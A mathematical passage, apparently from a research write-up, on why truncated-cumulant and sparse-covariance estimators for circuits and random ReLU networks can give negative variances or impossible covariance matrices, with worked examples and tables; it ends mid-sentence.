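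Whether a truncated estimate can describe a real distribution also depends on which statistics the estimator sets to zero and what values its variables take. For random counts and point patterns, an estimator can use factorial cumulants, which are the coefficients of $t^k/k!$ in $\log E[(1+t)^N]$ for a count $N$. A Poisson count with mean $\lambda$ has a first factorial cumulant of $\lambda$ and higher ones of zero, although all its ordinary cumulants equal $\lambda$. *Constructing, characterizing, and simulating Gaussian and higher-order point distributions* explains that a series of factorial cumulants can stop at a finite order above two and still describe a real point process, as long as the density and correlation functions meet certain constraints.

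For variables that take only the values 0 and 1, even $K=2$ is no longer special, because such a variable is not Gaussian unless it is constant. It therefore has infinitely many non-zero cumulants, but these all involve repeats of the same variable, and an estimator can work them out from $X^2=X$ instead of setting them to zero. Cumulants of distinct variables can be zero without contradiction, as they are for independent coins. In *Quantum and classical correlations in open quantum-spin lattices via truncated-cumulant trajectories* (2023), Verstraelen, Huybrechts and colleagues truncate at order two in this way for quantum spins, where products of operators on the same site also reduce to single operators. They know of no analogue of Marcinkiewicz's theorem for spins, and they report no unphysical results in any of their simulations.

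## Negative variances and negative squares from missing higher cumulants

Negative estimates for squares, which Christiano and colleagues introduce as a drawback of sparse tracking, can also occur with dense tracking from order three upwards. An estimator can have every cumulant up to order $K$ exactly right and still give a square a negative average, because the square's average also depends on cumulants above order $K$.

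Dense tracking at order two never produces a negative variance. If the covariance matrix of the earlier nodes is positive semidefinite, some Gaussian vector has that covariance matrix. The rules for a new gate compute the exact statistics of the sum or product of two entries of this vector. The matrix that includes the new gate is therefore also the covariance matrix of actual random variables, so it is positive semidefinite too.

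Truncation at order $K \ge 3$ can give negative estimates for the squares of polynomials of high enough degree. If the first $K$ cumulants of a variable $X$ are exact, so are its first $K$ moments, and the estimate of $E[p(X)^2]$ is exact for every polynomial $p$ of degree up to $K/2$. The lowest-degree $p$ for which this estimate can be negative is quadratic when $K=3$ and cubic when $K=4$ or $5$.

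### Order three: a variance of −6

Let $z$ be a standard Gaussian and $u=(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$. Then $u$ has mean 0, variance 1, third cumulant $s=2\sqrt2\approx2.83$ and fourth cumulant 12. An estimator with $K=3$ gets the mean, variance and third cumulant of $u$ exactly right, because they depend only on the cumulants of $z$, and the only nonzero one is the variance.

Suppose the circuit goes on to compute $q=u^2-su-1$. By multilinearity,

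$$\mathrm{Var}(q)=\mathrm{Var}(u^2)-2s\,\mathrm{Cov}(u^2,u)+s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The covariance of $u^2$ with $u$ is the third cumulant $s$, which the estimator has, and the variance of $u$ is 1. Expanding both copies of $u^2$ gives $\mathrm{Var}(u^2)=\kappa_4(u)+2$. The fourth cumulant lies beyond the truncation order, so the estimator drops it and uses 2 where the true variance is 14. It therefore computes $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ as $2-16+8=-6$ instead of $14-16+8=6$. If the last gate of the circuit multiplies $q$ by itself, the estimator's final estimate of the mean of $q^2$ is also $-6$, since $q$ has mean zero.

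The best linear prediction of $u^2$ from $u$ is $su+1$, and the polynomial $q$ is what remains of $u^2$ after subtracting it. This splits the variance of $u^2$ into an explained part, here $s^2=8$, and a remainder. The estimator gives the correct explained part but a total variance of 2, so the remainder is $-6$. Its values also imply a correlation of 2 between $u$ and $u^2$, where the true correlation is about 0.76. The third cumulant determines the covariance of $u$ and $u^2$, and the fourth determines the variance of $u^2$, so keeping the third while setting the fourth to zero can produce a contradiction.

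Covariance propagation avoids this contradiction by ignoring both the third and fourth cumulants. At $K=2$ it treats the covariance of $u^2$ with $u$ as zero and estimates the variance of $q$ as $2+8=10$, which is too high but still a possible variance. Adding the correct third cumulant lowers the estimate to $-6$, and then adding the correct fourth cumulant raises it to the true value of 6.

The problem does not end at $K=4$, however. With $\kappa_4(u)=12$ and both $\kappa_5$ and $\kappa_6$ at zero, the partition formula gives $u$ a fifth moment of $20\sqrt2$ and a sixth moment of 275. The polynomial

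$$r=u^3+2\sqrt2\,u^2-23u-4\sqrt2$$

then has an estimated average square of $-6$ again, while the true value is 858. As Marcinkiewicz's theorem implies, raising the truncation order further only moves the problem to squares of higher degree.

Averaging reduces the error in the quadratic case. The sum of $\nu$ independent squared Gaussians, rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, has $s^2=8/\nu$ and $\kappa_4=12/\nu$. With $q$ defined as before, the order-three estimate of $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is $2-8/\nu$, and the true value is $2+4/\nu$.

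| Number of squares $\nu$ | Estimated $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ at $K=3$ | True $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | 6 |
| 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | −0.67 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 2.04 |

The sum approaches a Gaussian as $\nu$ grows, and the missing fourth cumulant matters less and less.

### Order four: a uniform variable's sixth moment

For the second example, let $X$ be uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$, which gives it mean 0 and variance 1. Its distribution is symmetric, so it has no skewness and all its odd cumulants are zero. Its fourth moment is $9/5$, so $\kappa_4=9/5-3=-1.2$.

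Six copies of a variable with no odd cumulants contribute one block of six, fifteen splits into a block of four and a pair, and fifteen splits into three pairs:

$$E[X^6]=\kappa_6+15\kappa_4\kappa_2+15\kappa_2^3.$$

With $\kappa_6$ set to zero, the estimated average of $X^6$ is $-18+15=-3$. The average cannot be negative, because $X^6$ is the square of $X^3$, and its true value is $27/7$, or about 3.86. The estimator uses the exact cumulants up to order five, so the whole error comes from omitting $\kappa_6=48/7$, or about 6.86.

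A circuit that computes $X^2$, then $X^3$, then $X^3\cdot X^3$ from an input $X$ gives the same result at $K=4$. At lower orders the same circuit gives possible answers, 3 at $K=2$ and 7 at $K=3$. The negative value appears only once the estimator tracks $\kappa_4$. A uniform variable has thinner tails than a Gaussian, so its fourth cumulant is negative. The formula for the sixth moment multiplies that cumulant by 15, and the estimator omits $\kappa_6$, which would offset the reduction. The estimate is negative for any symmetric variable with variance 1 and $\kappa_4<-1$. For a fair coin with values $\pm1$, the estimate is $-15$, while the true sixth moment is 1.

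### The lowest possible sixth cumulant

A positive estimate for $E[X^6]$ does not settle the matter, because another square of the same degree may still be negative. Consider a variable with variance 1 and all odd cumulants zero, and write $m_4$ and $m_6$ for its fourth and sixth moments. By symmetry, the best prediction of $X^3$ from $1$, $X$ and $X^2$ uses $X$ alone, with coefficient $E[X^3\cdot X]=m_4$. The average square of the remainder is

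$$E[(X^3-m_4X)^2]=m_6-2m_4^2+m_4^2=m_6-m_4^2,$$

and this cannot be negative. Substituting $m_4=\kappa_4+3$ and $m_6=\kappa_6+15\kappa_4+15$ gives the condition

$$\kappa_6\ \ge\ \kappa_4^2-9\kappa_4-6.$$

Together with $\kappa_4\ge-2$, this bound is all that the moment matrix test requires of such a variable up to degree six. A variable reaches the bound only if $X^3=m_4X$ always holds, so its only possible values are $0$ and $\pm\sqrt{m_4}$. Forré's three-valued variable, with $\kappa_4=0$ and $\kappa_6=-6$, reaches it. For a general variance, the right-hand side becomes $\kappa_4^2/\kappa_2-9\kappa_4\kappa_2-6\kappa_2^3$.

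The zero-cumulant default passes exactly when $\kappa_4^2-9\kappa_4-6\le0$. This holds when $\kappa_4$ lies between the roots $(9\pm\sqrt{105})/2$, which are about $-0.62$ and $9.62$.

| Variable, scaled to variance 1 | $\kappa_4$ | Lowest possible $\kappa_6$ | Actual $\kappa_6$ | Does $\kappa_6=0$ pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, $\pm1$ | −2 | 16 | 16 | No |
| Uniform | −1.2 | 6.24 | 6.86 | No |
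| Gaussian | 0 | −6 | 0 | Yes |
| Two-sided exponential | 3 | −24 | 30 | Yes |
| Product of two independent Gaussians | 6 | −24 | 120 | Yes |
| $\pm\sqrt{103}$ with total probability 1/103, otherwise 0 | 100 | 9,094 | 9,094 | No |

The moment of order $2d$ equals $\kappa_{2d}$ plus terms in lower cumulants, and it must be at least the mean square of the part of $X^d$ explained by lower powers of $X$. Each even cumulant therefore has a minimum set by the cumulants below it, and the bound $\kappa_4\ge s^2-2$ is the case $d=2$. A truncated estimator sets the omitted cumulant to zero even when that minimum is positive.

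Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a variable that has variance 1, $\kappa_4=100$ and $\kappa_6=0$. Its sixth moment comes to $1{,}500+15=1{,}515$, which looks harmless. But the average square of $X^3-100X$ is

$$m_6-200\,m_4+10{,}000=1{,}515-20{,}600+10{,}000=-9{,}085.$$

The published figure of $-8{,}485$ comes from using the fourth cumulant, 100, in place of the fourth moment, 103. The slip does not affect the conclusion, because the estimate is negative for $X^3-aX$ with any $a$ from about 7.6 to 198. Its minimum is $-9{,}094$, at $a=103$.

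A variable with a fourth cumulant of 100 is usually close to zero and occasionally very large, like the one in the last row of the table. (No maximum entropy distribution has this variance and fourth moment.) The same rare events dominate $X$ and $X^3$, so $X$ predicts much of $X^3$. The explained part is $103^2=10{,}609$, about seven times the 1,515 that the estimator gives for the total. The uniform variable fails instead because its negative fourth cumulant makes the estimated total itself negative.

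### A ReLU neuron with a skewed input

If a neuron's input $Z$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average of a function $f(Z)$ has the expansion

$$\hat f_0+\frac{\kappa_3}{6}\hat f_3+\frac{\kappa_4}{24}\hat f_4+\frac{\kappa_5}{120}\hat f_5+\frac{\kappa_6+10\kappa_3^2}{720}\hat f_6+\cdots,$$

where $\hat f_k$ is the $k$-th Hermite coefficient of $f$ for a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. The leading term is the Gaussian average, and the others correct for the ways in which $Z$ differs from a Gaussian.

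The variance of the neuron's output requires the average of $f(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2$. Suppose that $Z$ has mean $-1$, variance 1 and third cumulant $-1$. The Gaussian average is then

$$\hat f_0=2\,\Phi(-1)-\phi(1)\approx0.0753,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function and density. The coefficient $\hat f_3$ equals the average third derivative of $f$. The second derivative of $f$ jumps from 0 to 2 at $z=0$, so this average is twice the Gaussian density there, $2\phi(1)\approx0.484$. The skewness correction is $-0.484/6\approx-0.0807$, and the estimated second moment becomes

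$$0.0753-0.0807\approx-0.0053.$$

The same correction reduces the estimated mean output from 0.0833 to 0.0430. Subtracting the square of this mean from the second moment gives a variance of about $-0.0072$.

These input statistics are possible. If $G$ has a gamma distribution with shape 4 and scale $\tfrac12$, then $Z=1-G$ has the required first three cumulants and a fourth cumulant of 1.5. For this input, we can integrate directly and compare the result with each truncation.

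| Terms included | Second moment of output | Mean of output | Variance of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian only | 0.0753 | 0.0833 | 0.0684 |
| Adding $\kappa_3$ | −0.0053 | 0.0430 | −0.0072 |
| Adding $\kappa_4=1.5$ | 0.0249 | 0.0430 | 0.0231 |
| Adding $\kappa_3^2$ | 0.0115 | 0.0363 | 0.0102 |
| Exact | 0.0151 | 0.0376 | 0.0137 |

The skewness correction has the right sign but is too large. It is equivalent to multiplying the Gaussian density by $1-(x^3-3x)/6$, where $x$ is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. This is a truncated Gram–Charlier expansion, which adjusts a Gaussian density by polynomial factors. The factor is negative when $x$ is above about 2.36. A left-skewed variable has a short right tail, but the formula gives part of that tail negative probability, and the squared ReLU is largest there.

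Rarely active neurons are the most prone to negative second-moment estimates, because their Gaussian term is small. With the skewness correction alone, the estimated second moment of a neuron whose input has mean zero turns negative when the skewness $\kappa_3/\sigma^3$ is below about $-3.76$. The threshold is about $-0.93$ if the mean is one standard deviation below zero, $-0.32$ at two standard deviations, and $-0.14$ at three.

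### Which corrections the 2026 algorithm keeps

At $K=3$, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues goes one term further than the skewness correction. It assigns each term in the expansion a number and keeps the terms whose number is at most $K$. The number starts at 1, and each cumulant of order $r$ in the term adds $r-1$, or $r-2$ if every neuron appears in that cumulant an even number of times. For a single neuron, the terms in $\kappa_3$ and $\kappa_4$ both get $1+2=3$, so the algorithm keeps them. It drops the terms in $\kappa_5$, $\kappa_6$ and $\kappa_3^2$, which all get 5. The rule reflects how quickly terms shrink with the network's width $n$. In a wide random network, a neuron's third and fourth cumulants are both typically of order $1/n$, so it makes little sense to keep one without the other.

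However, the algorithm tracks a single total for the layer instead of each neuron's fourth cumulant. It reconstructs the fourth cumulant of neuron $i$ by multiplying a rescaled version of this total by $\left(\sum_jW_{ij}^2\right)^2$. Two neurons whose squared incoming weights have the same sum therefore get the same fourth cumulant, even if one neuron's input has heavy tails and the other's has thin ones.

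For the neuron above, the fourth-cumulant term adds $0.0202\,\kappa_4$ to the second moment. It leaves the mean unchanged, because the relevant Hermite coefficient of ReLU is zero when $\mu=-\sigma$. The estimated variance is therefore positive only if the reconstructed $\kappa_4$ exceeds about 0.36. The correct value of 1.5 would give a variance of 0.0231, which is positive but about 70% too high. A layer-wide value of 0.1 would leave the estimate negative, at about $-0.0052$.

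A skewness of $-1$ would be exceptional in a random network of width 256, because third cumulants shrink like $1/n$. Practical experience suggests that negative variances are also uncommon at larger widths. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes an entry to a contest on estimating the mean outputs of random ReLU networks with width 1,024 and 16 layers. The entry used a version of the $K=3$ algorithm with an approximate fourth cumulant, and its mean squared error was about $2.1\times10^{-8}$, compared with $3.9\times10^{-6}$ for covariance propagation. Setting the skewness to zero in the last layer alone made the error ten times worse, so third cumulants still matter at this width, though they are evidently small enough for the expansion to work.

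The risk is greater in narrow networks. Wu and colleagues find that their algorithms perform poorly at low width, particularly in deep networks, and that raising $K$ can make the results worse. Negative or near-zero variances may contribute. The method has good guarantees only for random weights, and training can create the rarely active, strongly skewed neurons for which the expansion is least reliable.

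### How a negative variance affects later steps

A negative variance does not stop the calculation in an arithmetic circuit, and later steps can hide the error. In the first example, $q$ has an estimated mean of 0 and an estimated variance of $-6$. If the circuit squares $q$, the order-three rules give $q^2$ a mean of $-6$ and a variance of $2\cdot(-6)^2=72$. A real variable could have this mean and variance, but the square of a real variable cannot have a negative mean. Checking only the sign of the latest variance would miss the error.

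Networks with polynomial activation functions behave the same way, because their Hermite coefficients are polynomials in $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. The accuracy theorems of Wu and colleagues cover only these activation functions, so their proofs do not need to handle an undefined square root.

With ReLU, the outcome depends on the next weight matrix. A neuron with a variance of $-0.0072$ contributes that amount times its squared weight to the variance of each input in the next layer. In a wide layer, the positive variances of hundreds of other neurons will usually outweigh this contribution, and the run continues with a total that is slightly too low. In a narrow layer, or where one weight dominates, the total can be negative. For example, if a neuron in the next layer receives the faulty neuron's output with a weight of 1 and the output of an uncorrelated neuron of variance 1 with a weight of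 0.05, the estimated variance of its input is $-0.0072+0.0025=-0.0047$.

The next activation step then has no valid input, because it needs averages over a Gaussian with the estimated mean and variance, and no Gaussian has a negative variance. The published pseudocode for $K=2$ divides by the square root of the variance, and the ReLU formulas at any order depend on $\mu/\sigma$ and require $\sigma^2>0$. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the square root of a negative number either raises an error or returns "not a number" (NaN). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so the next full weight matrix spreads it to every neuron in the following layer, and the final estimate is unusable.

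A variance that is positive but far too small can do as much damage as a negative one, without causing an error message. The fourth-cumulant correction to the mean output of a ReLU contains a factor of $1/\sigma^3$. For an input with mean 0, variance 1 and $\kappa_4=0.1$, the correction is about $-0.0017$ and the estimated mean output is 0.397. If earlier errors have reduced the variance estimate to 0.01, the correction grows a thousandfold, to $-1.66$, while the Gaussian term falls to 0.04. The estimated mean output is then about $-1.62$, although ReLU never returns a negative number.

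Wu and colleagues' description of their algorithm includes no safeguard against any of this. At $K=1$ and $K=2$, each neuron's output variance is $E[\varphi(Y)^2]-E[\varphi(Y)]^2$ for an actual Gaussian $Y$, so it cannot be negative. At $K=3$ and above, both averages include corrections, so a nonnegative variance is no longer guaranteed. The full description in the technical supplement nevertheless uses the estimated variances from the matrix step directly in the Hermite coefficients, without setting a minimum, checking the sign, or specifying how to handle a variance at or below zero. Any safeguard would have to come from the implementation, such as the Python code that accompanies ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. The simplest patch is to raise every variance below some small positive floor to that floor, which avoids the undefined square root but can cause the $1/\sigma^3$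 problem instead.

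## Covariance matrices that are not positive semidefinite

A covariance matrix can be impossible even if every variance on its diagonal is positive, because some weighted sum of the variables may still have a negative variance. At order two, an estimator that tracks every covariance keeps the matrix positive semidefinite at every step, both in arithmetic circuits and in the network algorithm of Wu and colleagues. If the estimator leaves some covariances out and treats them as zero, a negative variance can occur with only three variables.

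### Dense tracking in circuits

The earlier argument for dense tracking applies to the whole covariance matrix as well as to single variances. If the estimated covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the earlier nodes is positive semidefinite, some Gaussian vector $(G_1,\dots,G_{k-1})$ has covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The order-two rules then give the exact mean, variance and covariances of $G_k=G_aG_b$, the output of a product gate applied to that vector. The enlarged matrix is therefore the covariance matrix of actual random variables, so it is also positive semidefinite.

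The product $G_aG_b$ is not Gaussian, so the enlarged vector is not jointly Gaussian. The argument still applies to the next gate, because it can start again with a new Gaussian vector that has the enlarged covariance matrix. This replacement loses accuracy, which is why the variance of $z^4$ came out as 16 instead of 96, but the matrix remains positive semidefinite.

The algebra behind the proof is also useful. Write $G_a=\mu_a+g_a$ and $G_b=\mu_b+g_b$, so that

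$$G_aG_b=\mu_a\mu_b+(\mu_bg_a+\mu_ag_b)+g_ag_b.$$

The bracket is a weighted sum of existing variables. The last term has zero covariance with every $g_j$, since third moments of centred Gaussians vanish, and its variance is $\delta=\sigma_{aa}\sigma_{bb}+\sigma_{ab}^2$. Let $t$ be the vector with $\mu_b$ in position $a$, $\mu_a$ in position $b$ (added together if $a=b$) and zeros elsewhere. The enlarged matrix is

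$$\begin{pmatrix}\Sigma&\Sigma t\\ t^{\top}\Sigma&t^{\top}\Sigma t+\delta\end{pmatrix}.$$

A weighted sum with weights $v$ on the old nodes and $w$ on the new node has variance $(v+wt)^{\top}\Sigma(v+wt)+w^2\delta$, and neither term can be negative.

For $(z_1+z_2)(1+z_2)$, the factors have means 0 and 1, variances 2 and 1, and covariance 1. The bracket reduces to $z_1+z_2$, with variance 2, and $\delta=2\cdot1+1^2=3$. The total variance of 5 is exact here because both factors are Gaussian. In general, part of every product gate's variance comes from its factors, and the rest is a new amount $\delta$ that the estimator treats as uncorrelated with everything before it.

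### The order-two network algorithm

A network layer with weight matrix $W$ turns the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into $W\Sigma W^{\top}$. This step cannot create a negative variance. For any vector of coefficients $v$, the weighted sum of the outputs has variance $v^{\top}W\Sigma W^{\top}v$, which is the variance $\Sigma$ already gives to the weighted sum of the inputs with coefficients $W^{\top}v$.

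The activation step is less obvious, because the algorithm calculates variances exactly and covariances approximately. For a neuron whose input has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\Sigma_{ii}>0$, let $Y_i$ be a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and let $c_i$ be the first Hermite coefficient of the activation function $\varphi$. The pseudocode of Wu and colleagues sets

$$\Sigma'_{ii}=\mathrm{Var}[\varphi(Y_i)],\qquad \Sigma'_{ij}=c_ic_j\Sigma_{ij}\quad(i\neq j).$$

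Mixing an exact diagonal with approximate entries elsewhere could in principle spoil a matrix. To see that it does not, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $c_i$. Then

$$\Sigma'=D\Sigma D+R,$$

where $R$ is diagonal with entries $r_i=\mathrm{Var}[\varphi(Y_i)]-c_i^2\Sigma_{ii}$. The matrix $D\Sigma D$ is the old matrix with each variable rescaled, so it is positive semidefinite. It remains to show that no $r_i$ is negative. By its definition, $c_i$ equals $\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi(Y_i),Y_i)/\Sigma_{ii}$, which is the slope of the best linear prediction of the neuron's output from its input. That prediction has variance $c_i^2\Sigma_{ii}$, so $r_i$ is the variance of the part that it misses. The Hermite series gives the same answer term by term:

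$$r_i=\sum_{k\ge2}\frac{1}{k!}\,\bigl(\hat\varphi_k^{(i)}\bigr)^2\,\Sigma_{ii}^{\,k}\ \ge\ 0.$$

For ReLU with a standard Gaussian input, $c_i=\tfrac12$ and $r_i\approx0.341-0.25=0.091$.

As with a product gate, part of each neuron's variance comes from a linear rule, and the rest is a separate, non-negative amount. Leaving out $R$ would keep the matrix positive semidefinite but make the variances too small. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and the related adjustments for odd $K$, the mean squared error on networks with four hidden layers no longer decreased as the width grew.

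The series for the covariances comes from *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024), which keeps several terms. Using more terms also keeps the covariance matrix positive semidefinite, as long as the variances stay exact. Each further term raises every entry of $\Sigma$ to a power and rescales the rows and columns, so it is positive semidefinite by Schur's product theorem. Keeping the variances exact adds only the diagonal entries of the omitted terms, which are non-negative.

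The reverse combination, with exact covariances and truncated variances, can produce a matrix that is not positive semidefinite. Two ReLU neurons with the same standard Gaussian input would have truncated variances of 0.25 and an exact covariance of 0.341, which implies a correlation of about 1.36.

### Covariances left out and set to zero

Both proofs need the whole matrix $\Sigma$. Sparse tracking supplies only part of it, and Christiano and colleagues show the consequence with three variables of mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator tracks $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)=\mathrm{Cov}(Y,Z)=0.9$ but not $\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)$, so it works with

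$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9&0\\0.9&1&0.9\\0&0.9&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are $1$ and $1\pm0.9\sqrt2$, and the smallest is about $-0.27$. For the combination $X-2Y+Z$, the estimated variance is

$$1+4+1-4(0.9)-4(0.9)+2(0)=-1.2.$$

$X$ and $Z$ are both strongly positively correlated with $Y$, so they must also be positively correlated with each other. The determinant of the matrix with $c$ in the missing position is $-(c-1)(c-0.62)$. It can't be negative, so the covariance must lie between 0.62 and 1, and zero is far outside that range. The later section on repairs covers proposals for a better value.

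A small circuit produces these numbers. Let $Y=z_1$, $X=0.9z_1+\sqrt{0.19}\,z_2$ and $Z=0.9z_1+\sqrt{0.19}\,z_3$, and suppose the estimator tracks every pair the later gates need except $(X,Z)$. It then computes the variance of $X+Z$ as 2 instead of 3.62, because it uses zero for the missing covariance of 0.81. It correctly computes the covariance of $X+Z$ with $Y$ as 1.8. Adding $-2Y$ then gives a variance of $2+4-7.2=-1.2$, while the true variance is 0.42. If the last gate squares $X+Z-2Y$, the estimator returns $-1.2$ for the mean of that square.

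The covariances that the estimator used in this example were all correct, but they are incompatible with the zero it put in place of the omitted one. Whether this can happen depends on which covariances are omitted. *Retaining positive definiteness in thresholded matrices* (Guillot and Rajaratnam, 2011) identifies the patterns that are always safe. A pattern can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each variable and a line for each covariance that is kept. Setting the other covariances to zero preserves positive definiteness for every starting matrix exactly when the points fall into separate groups, with a line between every two points in the same group and none between groups. The same condition applies to positive semidefinite matrices. The example doesn't meet it, because lines join $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$ but not $X$ to $Z$.

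Lists with separate complete groups are also safe inside a circuit, where later updates use the zeros. The estimator behaves as though the groups were independent. At each gate, the earlier nodes have the covariances of some Gaussian vector with independent groups. Dropping the new node's covariances with other groups leaves a valid covariance block for its own group. The empty list is the extreme case, where each variable is its own group.

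A covariance estimate can be positive semidefinite and still be inaccurate. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) considers a layer of $m$ neurons that all copy the same standard Gaussian input. The average of the neurons equals the input, so its variance is 1, but a method that ignores covariances estimates it as $1/m$.

Dropping only the weakest covariances does not guarantee a valid matrix either. Guillot and Rajaratnam give the example

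$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3&-3\\3&4&-1\\-3&-1&4\end{pmatrix},$$

which is positive definite, with determinant 6. The covariance of $-1$ corresponds to a correlation of just $-0.25$, against $\pm0.75$ for the others. Setting it to zero changes the determinant to $-8$.

If every variance in a covariance matrix exceeds the sum of the absolute covariances in its row, the matrix is positive definite. It remains so whichever covariances are set to zero, because removing them cannot increase the sums. Large groups of variables rarely meet this condition, even when each correlation is weak. In the first hidden layer of a random network of width 256, correlations between the neurons' inputs are typically around $1/16$. The absolute values of each neuron's 255 correlations add up to about 13, but the condition requires a sum below 1 for standardized variables.

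### Longer chains

With more variables in a row, weaker correlations are enough to cause trouble. Take $y_1,\dots,y_m$, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with its neighbours, and suppose that the estimator tracks nothing else. Christiano and colleagues work out the case $m=5$, for which the alternating sum $y_1-y_2+y_3-y_4+y_5$ has an estimated variance of

$$5-2\cdot4\cdot0.9=-2.2.$$

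For $m$ variables the estimate is $m-1.8(m-1)$, which decreases by 0.8 with each additional variable. (The published derivation has a plus sign before the covariance term, but its result is correct.) For comparison, let $y_1=z_1$ and $y_{j+1}=0.9y_j+\sqrt{0.19}\,z_{j+1}$. This circuit gives neighbouring variables the required covariance, and variables $k$ steps apart have covariance $0.9^k$.

| Variables in the chain | Smallest eigenvalue with zeros filled in | Estimated variance of alternating sum | True variance in this circuit |
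|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.6 | 1.02 |
| 5 | −0.56 | −2.2 | 1.06 |
| 10 | −0.73 | −6.2 | 0.85 |
| 100 | −0.80 | −78.2 | 5.76 |

For a chain of $m$ variables with neighbouring covariance $\rho$, the smallest eigenvalue is $1-2\rho\cos\bigl(\pi/(m+1)\bigr)$. The matrix is therefore impossible when $\rho$ exceeds about 0.71 for three variables, about 0.58 for five, and 0.5 for very long chains. With $\rho=0.9$, about 31% of the eigenvalues of a long chain are negative.

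Tracking fewer covariances can remove the problem. If the estimator keeps only the pairs $(y_1,y_2)$ and $(y_3,y_4)$ in the chain of five, the list consists of separate complete groups. The alternating sum then has an estimated variance of $5-3.6=1.4$, which is possible and much closer to the true 1.06 than $-2.2$ is. Adding the other two neighbouring covariances makes the estimate negative, even though both are correct.

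### The two-layer linear circuit

At order two, tracking every pair would avoid all this, so the case for sparse tracking rests on the time it saves. Christiano and colleagues examine the saving in a circuit with only linear steps. It takes $m$ independent Gaussian inputs $z$, computes $m$ intermediate values $y=Az$, and then computes $m$ outputs $x=By$. The goal is to estimate the variance of every output,

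$$\mathrm{Var}(x_i)=\sum_{j,k}B_{ij}B_{ik}\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_j,y_k),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(y_j,y_k)=\sum_lA_{jl}A_{kl}.$$

One matrix multiplication gives all $m$ variances exactly, because $x=BAz$ and the variance of $x_i$ is therefore the squared length of row $i$ of $BA$. The ordinary method takes about $m^3$ steps. The fastest known methods take about $m^{\omega}$ steps, with $\omega$ around 2.37, but they are impractical at ordinary sizes.

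Sparse tracking uses a list of pairs $(j,k)$ whose length is proportional to $m$. Each covariance takes $m$ multiplications, so the whole list takes on the order of $m^2$. Each output then needs a sum over the listed pairs, which also takes on the order of $m^2$ multiplications for all the outputs together. The total is smaller than for ordinary matrix multiplication by a factor of about $m$, and smaller than for the fastest methods by about $m^{\omega-2}$. With $m=1{,}000$ and a list of all variances and neighbouring pairs, the sparse estimate needs about 6 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the ordinary product. No method that reads all of $A$ and $B$ can improve on $m^2$ by more than a constant factor, since the two matrices have $2m^2$ entries.

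If each row of $A$ is a small random rotation of the row before it, the covariances decay exponentially with the distance between rows, so a sufficiently wide band of pairs around the diagonal gives an excellent approximation. But the outputs also depend on $B$. If a row of $B$ has alternating signs, the corresponding output is the alternating sum from the previous table, and a list limited to neighbouring pairs gives it a negative variance. For a row of five ones, the same list gives an estimate of 12.2, although the true variance is 21.3. Because this estimate is positive, the error can't be detected from the number alone.

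One would like to keep the saving and still return a possible matrix. In ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, the group offered \$5,000 in 2023 for a solution to either of two versions of this task:

- Given $m$ entries of an $n\times n$ matrix, including the diagonal, decide whether any positive semidefinite matrix has those entries.
- Given $A$ and the positions of $m$ entries, find a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with $AA^{\top}$ in those positions.

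The time limit for both was proportional to $nm$, apart from logarithmic factors. In the second task, $AA^{\top}$ is a valid matrix, but calculating all of it would cancel the time saving. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* reported later that year that no one had submitted a complete solution. ARC paid three partial prizes of \$500 and stopped expecting a natural estimator to fill in the matrix so that all weighted sums have non-negative variances at once. It now asks only that the estimated variance of a particular weighted sum be non-negative once the estimator has received a proof for that sum.

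### Two copies of one neuron

A positive semidefinite matrix can still contradict what the circuit says about its variables. Let $A$ and $B$ now be the outputs of two ReLU neurons that receive the same standard Gaussian input $z$. They are equal for every input, so the average of $(A-B)^2$ is zero. The network algorithm calculates each variance exactly, as $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.341$. Since they are different neurons, however, it takes their covariance from the first term of the series, $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1=0.25$. The estimated matrix is

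$$\begin{pmatrix}0.341&0.25\\0.25&0.341\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.591 and 0.091. It belongs to a pair of variables with a correlation of about 0.73, and the estimated average of $(A-B)^2$ is

$$0.341+0.341-2(0.25)\approx0.18.$$

A test for positive semidefiniteness cannot find this error. But the estimate violates respect for proofs, which together with linearity requires provably equal quantities to have equal estimates. The estimated variance and covariance should therefore agree, since they come from $A^2$ and $AB$. The dense circuit rules make the same kind of mistake with the two separate gates for $z_1z_2$ described earlier, whose squared difference they estimate as 2. In both cases, the estimator gives each copy a separate amount of variance ($\delta$ for a gate, $r_i$ for a neuron) and treats these amounts as uncorrelated, although they are the same for identical copies.

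The truncation causes much smaller errors for neurons that are only weakly related. Wright and colleagues tested the series on pairs of ReLU inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, over a range of means. The first term alone was off by at most 0.020, and four terms by at most 0.0004. For the two identical neurons, the first term is off by 0.091, and four terms reduce the estimated squared difference from 0.18 to about 0.009. Kuang and Lin avoid the truncation by deriving closed formulas for the covariances under several activation functions, including ReLU. These formulas give duplicated neurons a covariance equal to their variance, so their estimated difference is zero. Wu and colleagues argue that exact covariances would barely improve their results because neurons in a wide random network are only weakly correlated, but this argument does not cover a network that contains near-copies.

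Their own distillation experiment works towards such copies. Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. With $T_i$ and $S_i$ as the networks' $i$-th outputs on the same Gaussian input, the loss is

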